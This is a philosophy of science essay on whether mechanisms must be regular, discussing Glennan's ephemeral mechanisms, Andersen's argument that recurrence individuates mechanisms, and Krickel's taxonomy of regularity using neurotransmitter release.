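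A link can even be the first of its kind. In *Singular and General Causal Relations*, Glennan discusses Hitchcock's example that eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death. This is true, although nobody has ever done it. Glennan reads it as a claim about what would happen to anyone who did. If someone did eat the uranium and die, a true generalisation would cover the link between the two events, even though there had been no earlier instances. An ephemeral mechanism therefore needs links that would go the same way if the circumstances were repeated, whether or not they ever are.

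Glennan does not think that these generalisations make the links causal. When coffee makes him more active, his metabolism produces the effect on that occasion, and the generalisation about caffeine is true because many bodies work in much the same way. He even allows that there could be a "higgledy-piggledy" world in which causes determine their effects but follow no regular pattern. This view of causation is close to Anscombe's and Bogen's, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that, above the level of fundamental physics, a mechanism connects every cause with its effect. In a higgledy-piggledy world, no generalisation would describe the interactions, so by the 2009 definition there would be causes without ephemeral mechanisms.

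### Should the lunch guests count?

Even if every link is regular, we can't tell from that where the chain begins. Suppose one of Mitterrand's guests told a long story over coffee that delayed Barthes by two minutes, and without it he would have crossed the street before the truck came. Each step is regular, since long stories delay people, people who leave later arrive later, and trucks injure the people they hit. So the storyteller seems to be part of the mechanism, which supports Glennan's decision to include the guests.

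But the mechanic who got the truck running that morning qualifies in the same way, and so do whoever set the timing of the traffic lights and, further back, Barthes's parents. The condition on interactions excludes the name on the truck but none of these people. Without a further limit, the mechanism of Barthes's death includes most of the causal nexus behind it.

The condition that the arrangement must not belong to a multiply realised type can't set the limit, because we can't apply it until we decide what the arrangement includes. Glennan is right that laundry trucks, unlike guillotines, do not regularly kill French citizens, but he explains the injuries by treating the truck as a large vehicle, and large vehicles regularly kill pedestrians. The collision alone is of a common type, and the chain becomes unrepeatable only when we add the lunch and the walk. Whether Barthes died by an ephemeral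 mechanism therefore depends on how much of the afternoon we count as part of the mechanism.

Glennan's paper on Antietam gives a better answer, that a mechanism's boundaries depend on the question being asked. Historians usually say that the battle lasted about 12 hours, but there was a skirmish the evening before and occasional shooting the day after. Glennan doubts that there is a clear answer to whether these were part of the battle. However, historians usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and once they have settled on such a question, what belongs in the answer is no longer arbitrary.

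For example, a historian may ask why there was a battle at all. The answer involves Lee's decision to invade Maryland and McClellan's decision to pursue him, and it can treat each army as a single unit. A few more regiments or a few days' delay would make no difference. If the historian asks why the battle took place on 17 September rather than the 16th, the answer has to include individual divisions, their positions and the actions of many officers.

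The same approach works for Barthes. If we ask why the collision killed him rather than just bruising him, the relevant parts are the truck and his body, not the guests. If we ask why he was in the road at that moment rather than two minutes earlier, a guest who delayed him is relevant, but his parents are not, since he would have existed in either case. Glennan's list of parts makes sense as an answer to the second question.

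This improves on Salmon, for whom practical purposes determined which portion of the nexus an explanation covers. In Glennan's account, our interests determine only the question, and the facts then determine what made a difference. But part of the problem remains. The person who set the traffic lights may well have affected the timing as much as the guests did, and so may many others. Their contributions reach back for years, and the question about timing gives no reason to stop at lunch.

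### An unexplained suicide

Glennan imagines a graduate student whose mother dies in an accident, whose girlfriend leaves him and who fails his exams within a short time. In despair, he takes his own life. Glennan grants that these events led to the suicide but denies that listing them explains it, because there is no robust generalisation that students in this situation kill themselves. In his view, a narrative fails to explain to the extent that it fails to show that the outcome was necessary, though elsewhere in the paper he asks for "likelihood or necessity".

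This demanding standard resembles Hempel's requirement that an explanation show that the event was to be expected. Glennan had mentioned that requirement as a weakness of Hempel's theory, noting that we might be suspicious of it. The standard would also exclude the usual explanation of neurotransmitter release, since most impulses fail to trigger release.

Salmon's 1971 statistical test is more lenient. If the student's misfortunes raised his risk of suicide from very low to low, they count as relevant to the suicide. Glennan's definition could allow this too, since a change-relating generalisation can describe how a change in someone's circumstances changes a probability. He could then say that the narrative explains only a little, which fits his phrase "to the extent that" better than saying that we have no explanation.

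The story may also leave out something in the student's past that made these particular losses unbearable to him. A fuller narrative would describe it, as Glennan's account of Antietam describes McClellan's caution. But earlier battles provide independent evidence of McClellan's caution. Assuming without evidence that the student had a similar disposition would mean assuming a hidden regularity, which Bogen objected to in the case of synapses that fail.

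### The First World War, described coarsely and finely

Historians often say that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War. They also say that the alliances, the arms race and the way countries mobilised their reserves made the war more or less inevitable. The first explanation describes a chance arrangement that could not happen again, while the second describes a stable system.

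Glennan sees no contradiction here. The outbreak has only an ephemeral explanation if we describe it in fine detail, as a conflict that began on a particular date at a particular place, but if we describe it as a war between the great powers of Europe, the system may have been bound to produce it sooner or later. He treats the stock market crash of 2008 in the same way. We can explain it by particular decisions, such as the US authorities' refusal to rescue Lehman Brothers, or as another speculative bubble, like the one in shares of the French Mississippi Company in the 1720s.

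Virmajoki asks how the two explanations of the crash are related. If, as seems natural, the particular chain of events in 2008 was an instance of the general mechanism by which bubbles burst, then it was an instance of a multiply realised type and so was not ephemeral by Glennan's definition. Virmajoki adds that people often plan their actions as instances of a type. An air force that bombs a city follows a general procedure for bombing cities, and if the raid goes to plan, it is hard to see how it could be anything but an instance of that procedure.

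Glennan could reply that whether a mechanism is ephemeral depends on how we describe it. The events of 2008 are a one-off if we describe them as the decisions that brought down Lehman Brothers, but not if we describe them as the bursting of a bubble. His remarks about the First World War seem to commit him to this view. It affects the whole dispute about regularity, because any event, even the firing of a neuron, is unique if we describe it in enough detail, and almost any event is typical if we describe it generally enough.

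Some disagreements remain even when everyone uses the same description. Many historians think the Allies were almost certain to win the Second World War once the United States joined, because American industry was so large and so safe from attack. Others think the result depended on luck, such as the American aircraft carriers being away when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. These historians agree about what they are explaining but disagree about whether it would still have happened if small things had gone differently.

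Glennan illustrates this kind of contingency with a marble. If it is dropped into a bowl, it ends up at the bottom wherever it lands. If it is dropped onto an upturned bowl, where it ends up depends on exactly where it lands and how it is spinning. He holds that a mechanism is ephemeral to the extent that its organisation is contingent in this sense.

However, sensitivity to small changes differs from happening only once. A coin toss is extremely sensitive to how the coin is flipped, yet people toss coins all the time. The Allied victory happened once, but it may have been nearly certain. Barthes's death was both sensitive to small changes and unrepeated, which makes the difference easy to overlook. Only the lack of repetition matters to the question of whether mechanisms must recur.

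### The minimal definition

In 2012, Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson proposed a definition meant to capture what the new mechanists had in common: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities and activities organised in such a way that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Glennan adopted it in his paper on Antietam and used a slightly different version in his 2017 book, *The New Mechanical Philosophy*. This "minimal" definition is now in general use, and it leaves out regularity partly because of ephemeral mechanisms.

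Carl Craver, reviewing the book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, writes that the definition avoids "unnecessary squabbles" about whether mechanisms must be regular. It does so by leaving the question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that people can interpret terms such as "responsible for" strictly or loosely, depending on what they need. The minimal definition is also looser than Glennan's 2009 one because it doesn't mention generalisations. Taken literally, it doesn't require even the links of a chain to be regular.

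In a review of *The New Mechanical Philosophy*, Thomas Polger reports that Glennan now sorts phenomena by whether they happen once, recur in the same system or recur across many systems. Examples would be, respectively, Barthes's death, the eruptions of Old Faithful and the release of neurotransmitter.

Polger objects that nearly any arrangement of things, however temporary or coincidental, now counts as a mechanism if it produces something on some occasion, so there must be mechanisms for typos and car accidents. Glennan could agree, since his main example is a car accident. But if everything that produces an effect is a mechanism, the word no longer picks out a special part of the causal nexus, as it was introduced to do.

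Polger also points out that Glennan needs such a broad definition because Glennan explains causation in terms of mechanisms. Some causal chains happen only once, so if mechanisms had to recur, Glennan would have to deny that those chains were causal. Polger doubts that this theory of causation will win many supporters, and anyone who rejects it does not have this reason to accept one-off mechanisms. The argument from historical explanation remains, because it depends only on how historians explain particular events.

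### Mechanisms and causal stories

In *Mechanisms, singular and general* (2018), the philosopher Daniel Little looks at a similar case and comes to the opposite conclusion. During a windstorm, an unusually strong gust hits a building crane at 3:20. The operator tries to adjust the crane's extension at 3:21, parts of the structure fail one after another, and by 3:25 the crane has come down. Wind does not usually bring down cranes, and this one might have stayed up if the operator had acted a few minutes earlier or later.

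Little accepts that each step has a causal explanation that refers to repeatable mechanisms, such as the way a steel frame loses strength when twisted. But he denies that the steps add up to a larger mechanism, because the circumstances were nearly unique, so he calls the whole a unique causal sequence. By contrast, he considers a nuclear reactor accident in which a valve sticks, coolant stops reaching the fuel and the fuel overheats. He counts this sequence as a mechanism because it has occurred in a number of plants.

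Little and Glennan agree that the links recur but the whole chain happens only once. They disagree only about whether to call the chain a mechanism, and an accident investigator would write the same report either way, so "ephemeral mechanism" may be just another name for a causal story. Franklin-Hall complains that accounts of mechanistic explanation have not gone beyond the slogan that "some explanations show how things work". Her complaint is especially hard to answer for a chain that happens once, because there is no stable system whose workings one could describe.

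Glennan would say that his account gives historians standards for a good causal story, which has to mention the properties that mattered and describe things at the level at which they interact. These standards are useful, but it isn't clear that they depend on the idea of a mechanism. Virmajoki makes this point with an example from Woodward. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm, and a generalisation connects the two, but barometers do not cause storms. To leave the barometer out of the mechanism of a storm, we already need to know which generalisations are causal. If so, we ignore the name on the truck because we know it is causally irrelevant, and we could do that without using the word "mechanism".

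Glennan agrees that one can't define the interactions in a mechanism without saying what would happen if something changed, and he regards Woodward's theory as a partner to his own. But he replies that the dependence goes both ways. To know why a harder impact would have caused worse injuries, we have to look at the mechanisms inside the body.

In another of Virmajoki's examples, planes bomb a city and destroy it. If those planes had not been available, the commanders would have sent others, with the same result. Those particular planes made no difference to whether the city survived, so an explanation that listed only what made a difference would leave them out. A history of the raid that described the actual chain of events would include them, because they destroyed the city. Virmajoki prefers explanations in terms of what made a difference, but thinks Glennan's approach is essentially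 right for the most complex historical processes, partly because it keeps track of what actually happened.

Social scientists also study single chains. Political scientists, for example, use process tracing to look for evidence of each step between a suspected cause and its outcome within one case, such as the events that led to a particular war. The surviving evidence often fits more than one possible history. In *The Roles of Possibility and Mechanism in Narrative Explanation*, Daniel Swaim (2018) argues that a causal mechanism gives us a reason to prefer one of these histories, and that a narrative without a mechanism explains nothing.

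Swaim's argument supports Glennan's view that the links must be regular. A proposed mechanism makes one history more credible than another only if we have reason to think that it works, and this reason usually comes from other cases. Investigators can believe that twisting weakened the crane's frame because engineers know what twisting does to steel. The argument gives much less support to calling the entire chain a mechanism, since nobody has seen that chain anywhere else. An engineer who knows about the stuck valve can check another reactor for the same sequence, but after the crane collapse an engineer can at most look for one of its links.

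## Andersen's argument that recurrence picks mechanisms out, 2011 to 2012

Little refuses to call the crane's collapse a mechanism because nothing like the whole sequence has happened anywhere else. Many philosophers use the word this way, but the usage needs a justification. Holly Andersen gave a detailed one in two papers, the first a reply in a dispute about laws of nature.

### Do mechanisms depend on laws?

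The new mechanists had offered mechanisms as an alternative to explanation by laws. Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, argued that mechanisms cannot replace such explanation, because they depend on laws. He agreed that biology has hardly any strict laws, which hold everywhere without exception. But he thought it has plenty of what the philosopher Sandra Mitchell calls pragmatic laws, generalisations that people can use to predict, explain or manipulate things. A pragmatic law describes a regularity with some stability, meaning it holds across a range of conditions, and some strength, which depends on how probable one thing makes another.

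Neither has to be great. One of Leuridan's examples is John Snow's study of the 1854 cholera epidemic. Snow recorded 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by a company whose water was grossly polluted, and 5 per 10,000 houses supplied by a rival whose water was free of sewage. Most households with polluted water had no deaths, so the regularity was weak, but it was a good enough reason to change the water supply.

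Leuridan made four claims:

1. There are no mechanisms without regularities, both in what the mechanism does as a whole and in what its parts do.
2. There can be regularities with no mechanism underneath them.
3. An adequate model of a mechanism has to include pragmatic laws.
4. People can establish a pragmatic law without knowing of any mechanism underneath it.

If all four are true, mechanisms need laws but not the reverse, and it would be odd to think that mechanisms could replace laws.

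Andersen, in *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities*, replied in 2011 that Leuridan had conflated laws with regularities. She accepted that mechanisms require regularities, but argued that laws do too. In her view, "regularities are what laws describe and what mechanisms explain". The new mechanists wanted to replace laws but had never proposed to do without regularities.

Andersen uses the fourth claim to support the mechanists. Leuridan had pointed out that early geneticists knew regular patterns of inheritance, and called them laws, before anyone knew what produced them. She answers that researchers wanted to know why the patterns held, and found mechanisms that explained them. A regularity without a known mechanism is therefore a good place for research to begin. The same applies to the regularities inside a mechanism. An account of genetic transmission relies on the regular copying of DNA,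 and a smaller mechanism of molecular interactions explains the copying.

This reply is convincing about laws, but it takes for granted that mechanisms explain regularities. Leuridan saw that unreliable synapses like Bogen's did not threaten his first claim, since a low probability can also be a pragmatic law. He thought a real exception would be a mechanism that produced something only once, but he doubted that there were any, at least among the organised systems the new mechanists study. He suggested that a causal relation that occurs only once is the product of a sequence of events of the kind Salmon described.

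Carl Craver and Marie Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, replied that this is true by definition, because Leuridan had defined the relevant systems as stable arrangements that produce stable behaviour, so none of them could behave in a certain way only once. Craver had helped to write the 2000 definition, which includes the phrase "regular changes", but he and Kaiser now held that what matters is how a mechanism works when it works, however seldom that is. They treat a one-off causal chain as a limiting case of a mechanism, at the far end of a scale that also includes a rusty chainsaw that hardly ever starts. They also say they depart from Andersen's view that mechanisms explain stable regularities.

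Part of their case is a thought experiment about causation. In a world that contains only two billiard balls, the balls drift towards each other, collide once and fly apart for ever. It seems obvious that they interacted, although nothing like it happens before or after. So whether one thing acts on another apparently depends on those two things, not on what similar things do elsewhere.

Andersen can accept all of this. The collision is causal, but that world contains nothing else, such as air molecules or shouting players, to separate it from. Her main argument for recurrence concerns a world like ours, where many things happen at once and we have to decide which of them belong to the mechanism.

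### Finding a mechanism in a crowd of causes

Andersen's second paper, *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, appeared online in 2011 and in print in 2012. In it Andersen defends a regularity requirement by pointing to regularity's role in "individuating mechanisms against a background of other causal processes". To individuate a mechanism is to settle what counts as that one mechanism and what lies outside it. Spelled out in steps, the argument is:

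1. Many causal processes run through any place where a mechanism is working.
2. Only some of them belong to the mechanism.
3. A single occurrence does not show which ones belong together, or where the chain starts and stops.
4. When a sequence recurs, its surroundings and its history vary, and the part that stays the same stands out.
5. So a mechanism has to recur, and a one-off causal chain is not a mechanism.

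Little's example of the reactor accident shows why this is appealing. Suppose a valve sticks in each of three reactors. The first valve had corroded, a worker had fitted the second badly, and the third was faulty when it left the factory. The three histories have little in common until the valve sticks, but then coolant stops reaching the fuel in each plant, and the fuel overheats. Afterwards the histories separate again. One plant reopens within a few years, one never does, and the third becomes the subject of a long lawsuit. Comparing the three histories therefore reveals a shared stretch that begins when the valve sticks and ends when the fuel overheats.

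Machamer and colleagues had admitted that where a mechanism begins and ends is partly up to the investigators. Recurrence seems to offer a firmer way to set those boundaries. It would also explain why Glennan had such trouble saying where the mechanism of Barthes's death began, since the death happened only once and nobody can compare that afternoon with a similar one that followed a different morning.

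Recurrence can help pick out even a mechanism that has no clear beginning. Andersen's 2014 survey, *A field guide to mechanisms*, mentions William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's objection that many mechanisms, such as the one behind the body's daily rhythms, run in cycles and so have no clear start-up or finish conditions. Because a cycle repeats, we can tell how long one round takes and which processes repeat in time with it.

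However, the third step is ambiguous. It could mean that we can't tell from a single occurrence where the boundaries are, or that a single occurrence has no boundaries. The first is a claim about evidence, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a chain could have boundaries that nobody can find. The second would support the conclusion, but it is much harder to establish. The three reactors illustrate only the first. If the valve had stuck in just one reactor, the fuel would have overheated for the same reasons, and it isn't obvious that the sequence would have lacked a beginning.

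Andersen may not need the stronger reading, since she cares more about how scientists explain things than about the metaphysics of causes. In the *Field guide* she describes how researchers start with a regularity they want to explain, work out exactly where and when it occurs, and then break the mechanism responsible for it into parts. She argues that these methods would fail for a chain that happens only once, because nobody can run repeated experiments on it.

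She also separates two senses of "mechanism" there. In the first, which she finds in the work of Machamer, Darden, Craver and Bechtel, a mechanism is something scientists investigate, and it has to be regular, so some causal relationships belong to no mechanism. In the second, which she finds in Glennan, the whole world consists of mechanisms, and any causal chain counts as one, even if it could happen only once. Every causal relationship then belongs to a mechanism, which she thinks makes the concept much less useful for describing scientific practice.

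This makes the dispute look partly verbal, as Little's disagreement with Glennan did. But Andersen's first sense has an advantage, because philosophers introduced the word "mechanism" to mark off part of the causal nexus, and only a sense that excludes some causes can do that.

### Explaining one case by its type

Andersen's other argument is about what scientists explain. Krickel quotes her as saying that "What happens when a single neuron fires once is not the target". The target is what happens when neurons fire in general. In *What Would Hume Say?*, Andersen likewise argues that a mechanism can explain a single occurrence only by placing it in a type of occurrence.

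Sometimes a researcher wants to know about a single thing, such as one ion channel in one cell in a dish. Andersen holds that the general mechanism still explains what that channel did. The researcher understands it by knowing how channels of its kind work, although that general account was itself worked out by studying individual channels.

Belonging to a type can't be enough, because a sample of hexed salt also belongs to a type whose members all dissolve in water. Andersen has an answer to this objection. She means types of causal chain, and the spell is not part of the chain because it causes nothing.

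Craver and Kaiser give more troublesome examples. Epidemiologists might ask how AIDS first reached South Korea, archaeologists might ask how maize cultivation began in North America, and evolutionary biologists might study a single speciation event. These researchers want to know how one particular thing came about, and they may not care whether it happened elsewhere. Andersen would class many such explanations as historical rather than scientific. The distinction is coherent, and Glennan draws a similar one, but it doesn't match the boundaries between professions. An epidemiologist who traces an infection to its first carrier uses the same training, and much of the same evidence, as one who studies how infections spread in general.

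Craver and Kaiser also give an example of a single history supporting general knowledge. Biologists expect heredity to work in much the same way in related species because those species inherited it from common ancestors. The process that produced the tree of life happened only once, yet it gives biologists a reason to apply what they learn from fruit flies to other animals.

Andersen could say that biologists understand this process through types such as mutation and inheritance, which recur constantly. That seems right, but an engineer can also explain the crane's collapse by placing each step in a type, starting with what twisting does to steel, although the collapse as a whole belongs to no recurring type. So explaining a single case requires only that its links recur, which Glennan had already accepted. To show that the whole chain must recur, Andersen needs the argument about individuation.

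### How regular, and where

Andersen's 2011 reply to Leuridan left open how regularly a mechanism's start-up conditions must lead to its finish conditions, and how often a phenomenon must occur before anyone needs a mechanism to explain it. In the longer paper, she answered with a taxonomy based on how regular a mechanism is and at which point, rather than on whether it is regular.

Krickel's summary of the taxonomy gives four places to look:

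- **Inputs:** how regularly the relevant inputs arrive.
- **Triggering:** how reliably an input sets the mechanism off.
- **Links:** how stable the connections between the components are.
- **Outcome:** how reliably the mechanism brings about the phenomenon.

The first of these affects only how often the mechanism gets a chance to work. The other three together determine how often it succeeds once an input has arrived. If T means that the input triggers the mechanism, L that the links between the components hold, and O that the outcome follows, then

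P(success) = P(T) × P(L, given T) × P(O, given T and L)

Very different mechanisms can have the same overall success rate. One might respond to only 10% of its inputs but never fail once it has started. Another might respond to every input and run smoothly up to its last step, which works only 10% of the time. Each would succeed on 100 out of 1,000 inputs, so anyone who counted only inputs and outcomes would think they were equally regular.

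| Out of 1,000 inputs | Fails at triggering | Fails at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Times the mechanism starts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Successes | 100 | 100 |
| Successes if every input triggers it | 1,000 | 100 |
| Successes if the last step always works | 100 | 1,000 |

A drug that made triggering certain would increase the first mechanism's output tenfold but would not change the second's. When the first mechanism fails, nothing happens after the input, whereas the second goes through nearly the whole sequence before failing. A researcher could therefore tell them apart by recording one of the middle steps.

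Unreliability can also be spread along the chain. If a mechanism has five steps that each work about 63% of the time, it again succeeds on roughly 10% of inputs. Perfecting any one step would raise the success rate only to about 16%.

The same distinction applies to neurotransmitter release, where a missing vesicle and a vesicle that doesn't fuse are failures at different points. Bogen doesn't distinguish between them in his argument. On Andersen's approach, "irregular" is too crude a description of release, and it is useful for a physiologist to know where the irregularity lies.

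### When failure is regular

Andersen accepts that a mechanism can be regular even if it fails more often than it succeeds. According to Krickel, she thinks this can happen either when the mechanism succeeds in a consistent percentage of cases, even a low one, or when researchers can identify something that interfered each time it failed.

If an old car starts on about one morning in five, month after month, and nobody knows why it fails on the others, it is regular in the first way. If it fails only on damp mornings, it is regular in the second. The second way requires every failure to have a cause, an assumption Bogen called an article of faith in the case of synapses. The first way doesn't require this, so it is Andersen's better answer to Bogen, though Krickel objects to both ways.

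Andersen adds that the low rate of release is useful. She cites a rate of about 10% and says that a larger mechanism, which includes release, relies on this low rate to reduce noisy firing at synapses. On her account, a mechanism's low success rate can be part of how a larger system works, and a mechanism that succeeded every time might harm that system.

Her point depends on distinguishing regularity in a mechanism, where one stage dependably leads to the next, from regularity in a phenomenon, where there is a pattern to explain. A release rate of 10% is low regularity of the first kind, but if the rate is consistent, it is a regularity of the second kind, and researchers can look for a mechanism that keeps it at that level. Since release rates vary between terminals and over time, they would probably have to do this separately for each kind of terminal. The function Andersen describes doesn't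 depend on the exact rate, because any low rate would leave many impulses without an effect.

Craver and Kaiser complain that, by Leuridan's standards, a mechanism that works one time in a million counts as regular, because that probability can be written down as a generalisation. Andersen's first condition is tolerant enough to face a similar complaint. If any consistent rate will do, calling a mechanism regular tells us very little about how often it works. Her requirement still excludes causal chains that happen only once. In *What Would Hume Say?* she writes that mechanisms must be regular at least in the sense of "not being one-off causal chains". The requirement now demands very little reliability and mainly requires that mechanisms recur.

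### Things that are always there

Whether this demand is justified depends on how well recurrence picks out mechanisms, and one difficulty is that too many things recur. Whenever a neuron releases transmitter, gravity is acting on the cell, the cell has a supply of energy, and the animal it belongs to was conceived earlier. These conditions are as constant as the opening of the calcium channels. If the mechanism were whatever stays the same from one release to the next, it would include gravity and extend back to the animal's conception.

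The natural reply is to compare releases with occasions when no release happens. Gravity acts on resting neurons too, and the animal's parents existed before both kinds of occasion. But release is much more common when an impulse arrives than when none does. Similarly, Little requires a mechanism's sequence to recur "across a range of background conditions", so that the mechanism excludes whatever varies between instances. In the *Field guide*, Andersen says that researchers who study the boundaries of a regularity also look for the environmental factors that support it from outside the mechanism.

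This reply excludes gravity and the parents, but it changes the argument. Comparing cases with and without a factor is Salmon's test of statistical relevance, so differences in frequency now sort the causes, and recurrence only supplies the cases to compare. The reply also puts some factors on the wrong side of the mechanism's boundary. Franklin-Hall's idle vibration follows every exposure to transmitter and never occurs otherwise, so no comparison of natural cases will exclude it. Temperature does affect release, so a comparison would include it, although physiologists usually treat it as a background condition. Researchers could suppress the vibration and see whether anything else changed, but then they would be drawing the boundary by experiment.

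Andersen can make the weaker claim that recurrence is necessary for picking out a mechanism, even if it isn't sufficient. That would still exclude one-off chains, but her case would then depend on whether other methods could pick out mechanisms without recurrence.

### Which events count as repeats?

The argument also seems circular. To see what two events have in common, one first has to decide that they are instances of the same thing. No two releases of transmitter are exactly alike, because they happen in different cells at different times, with different processes around them. An observer who ignores these differences already treats them as outside the mechanism, and so has drawn part of the boundary before comparing the events.

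The best answer is that researchers can start with a rough boundary and improve it. They pick a phenomenon, such as the appearance of transmitter in the cleft, collect cases of it, see what the cases share, and then revise their idea of the phenomenon. Andersen stresses how difficult this first stage is. One of her examples is Galileo's law of odd numbers, according to which the distances a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. To find it, Galileo had to work out which falls belonged to the same type. He had to discover that the time mattered and the size of the body didn't, and he did this without knowing how gravity works.

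So the circle isn't vicious, but cases that share an outcome may not share a mechanism. Broken windows recur, but baseballs cause some of them and burglars or explosions cause others. Andersen notes that several distinct mechanisms may produce one regularity, and that one mechanism may produce many. Someone who compared all broken windows would find little in common except glass and a blow. They would learn more by sorting the windows by how they broke, but that requires some knowledge of the separate mechanisms. Researchers can do this if they have enough cases and are willing to try different groupings, which is roughly how medical researchers divide one disease into two.

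The reply is a partial concession, because it lets the choice of phenomenon set the first boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia goes further and holds that relevance to the phenomenon determines what belongs to a mechanism. If so, a single event might also provide a boundary, since it can be a phenomenon.

### Could a single case supply its own boundary?

We can ask, of each thing that came before an event, whether the event would still have happened without that thing. A historian can use this test to leave the name on the laundry truck out of the story of Barthes's death and keep the truck's speed in, without needing a second accident. If the test works, the third step of Andersen's argument is false, because a single occurrence would be enough to show what belongs to the chain.

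Andersen replies that the test includes too much, since the truck would not have hit Barthes if his parents had never met, and the test gives no reason to stop tracing causes before reaching them. Andersen adds that recurrence did provide a stopping point in the case of the reactors.

The test can also fail to give a clear answer. Craver and Kaiser describe two neurons, A and B, which both connect to a third neuron, C. C fires half the time when A fires alone, half the time when B fires alone, and never spontaneously. On one occasion all three fire. C might have fired without A, because B might have been enough. If A and B act independently, there is a one-in-three chance each that only A was effective, that only B was, and that both were.

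Recurrence doesn't help Andersen's argument here either. Craver and Kaiser designed the example to show that one can know all the relevant regularities and still not know what caused what on a particular occasion. Ten thousand more trials would confirm the probabilities without revealing which neuron made C fire this time. To find out, one would have to look more closely at that occasion, for example by checking whether any transmitter crossed from A to C.

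Her best reply is that, in practice, what we say about single cases depends on recurrence somewhere. We can dismiss the name on the truck only because of what we learned from other cases about paint and injuries. Someone who had seen only this accident, and nothing else like any part of it, would not know what to leave out.

This is true, but the knowledge comes from the recurrence of the links, and the links recur in Glennan's ephemeral mechanisms too. We can judge that paint doesn't break bones even if the lunch with Mitterrand happens only once. The recurrence of the whole chain gives us a reason to treat a particular stretch of causes as a unit with a set beginning and end, which is a real gain in the case of the reactors. When a chain happens only once, we can still say what made a difference to what, but where we begin the chain depends on the question we are asking.

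### Actual and possible recurrence

In a passage Krickel quotes from the 2012 paper, Andersen also says that the regularity in question is "actual and not counterfactual". The sequence must therefore happen more than once, not just be able to.

Krickel finds this plausible for biology, for several reasons. The standard examples recur. Natural selection makes members of a species alike, so the same mechanisms run in all of them. Biological processes that happened only once, but would have happened again in the right circumstances, are hard to find. And philosophers have great trouble saying what makes claims about unrealised possibilities true.

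Another reason, from the individuation argument, is that nobody can compare repeats that are only possible. Possible recurrence is also too weak a requirement. If someone could arrange the same lunch, the same walk and the same truck, a man like Barthes would presumably die again. Almost any causal chain would therefore count as regular, and the requirement would exclude almost nothing.

But if a mechanism must actually recur, then whether a process counts as one can depend, strangely, on what happens afterwards. Suppose an engineer builds a new kind of pump and runs it once. That run was an instance of a mechanism if the engineer runs the pump again the next day, but not if a fire destroys it overnight and nobody ever builds another, although the pump did exactly the same thing in either case. Craver and Kaiser's example of two billiard balls suggests that whether something is a cause shouldn't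 depend on events elsewhere, and many people would expect the same of mechanisms.

Andersen could reply that many descriptions depend on later events. A first child becomes an eldest child only if the parents have another, and nobody thinks this changes anything about the first birth. "Mechanism" could likewise describe an event by its place in a series. But mechanisms are supposed to explain things, which weakens the comparison. The engineer can explain how the pump moved the water on the first evening by describing its valves and pistons, and the explanation seems no worse if there is a fire.

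In her later work, Andersen relaxes the requirement. According to the *Field guide*, mechanisms are things that "do or straightforwardly could recur", and scientists study some unique events, such as the origin of a species, as potentially repeatable. In *What Would Hume Say?* she goes further, writing that placing an event in a group of other instances, even merely possible ones, already means treating it as a kind of regularity. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2012 paper.

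The word "straightforwardly" may be an attempt to keep the strengths of both positions. The pump could easily have run again, since it was still there with its parts in order, whereas nobody could easily have reassembled the people and traffic that put Barthes in the truck's path. This difference matches most people's sense of which was a mechanism. But how easily something could recur is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much of the original one insists on repeating. Glennan also thinks a mechanism can be more or less ephemeral. If possible recurrence is enough, he and Andersen agree that a chain that happens once can be a mechanism, and disagree only about how easily it must be able to happen again.

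## How much regularity is enough: Krickel's comparative account, 2018

Textbooks give a mechanism as the general explanation of neurotransmitter release, even though most impulses trigger no release. Krickel asks how this general explanation can be true, and what distinguishes it from a false one. These questions would remain even if everyone agreed that release recurs often enough to count as a mechanism.

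Krickel treats an explanation as a description of the world, and assumes that the world contains individual runs of mechanisms, each at one place and time. A type is a description that many runs fit. Facts about individual runs must therefore make a general explanation true. She doesn't take a position on whether a one-off causal chain can be a mechanism. Her question arises either way, because Glennan and Andersen both accept that some explanations are general.

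Older theories of explanation don't answer it. Hempel's theory requires the outcome to be probable, and release usually isn't. Salmon and Peter Railton dropped that requirement, but their theories were about single events, and Krickel finds it unclear how to extend them to types.

She sets two standards for an answer. It has to count the clear cases, such as release, as true explanations. It also has to explain why a certain kind of regularity makes an explanation true, so a percentage chosen to fit the examples isn't enough.

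### The definitions she rejects

Krickel applies "regular" to the whole sequence of a mechanism and the phenomenon it brings about. She begins with factual regularity, which requires only that the sequence has actually happened more than once. This requirement doesn't cover failures, so she considers several ways of adding to it.

| Name | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Deterministic regularity | Every run of the mechanism brings about the phenomenon |
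| Stochastic regularity | More than half of the runs bring it about |
| Frequented regularity | A consistent percentage of the runs bring it about |
| Interrupted regularity | Whenever a run fails, one can identify something that interfered |
| Reverse regularity | Every instance of the phenomenon comes from the mechanism |

Neurotransmitter release is a counterexample to deterministic regularity, and to stochastic regularity wherever release fails more often than it succeeds. Krickel adds that the 50% threshold is arbitrary. It is hard to see why a mechanism that succeeds half the time should explain nothing, while one that succeeds slightly more often explains its phenomenon. Rusakov and colleagues give average release probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 for synapses in the central nervous system, with experiments in living animals suggesting values towards the low end. If the threshold mattered,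 the same sequence of steps would explain release at only some of these synapses.

Andersen thought a mechanism that usually fails could still be regular in two ways, which Krickel calls frequented and interrupted regularity. Krickel objects to frequented regularity on the grounds that release probabilities vary between terminals and over time. The evidence is mixed. Ermolyuk, Alder and colleagues (2012), in *Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter Release Efficacy by Variable Ca2+ Influx*, report that the probability varies widely even among synapses on the same axon. But Akbergenova, Cunningham and colleagues (2018), in *Characterization of developmental and molecular factors underlying release heterogeneity at Drosophila synapses*, watched single vesicles fuse at a fruit fly nerve-muscle connection with about 300 release sites. The probability differed from site to site but was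 stable at each one, even during rapid stimulation. Andersen could therefore find a consistent rate at each of those sites, though no single rate would hold for release in general.

Krickel's other objections to frequented regularity don't depend on the physiology. A success rate of 0% is steady, so everything that never causes cancer would explain cancer. Setting a minimum above zero brings back the problem of an arbitrary threshold. And if a mechanism brings about a phenomenon in a steady 5% of its runs, we still need to know why it explains that phenomenon rather than whatever happens in the other 95%.

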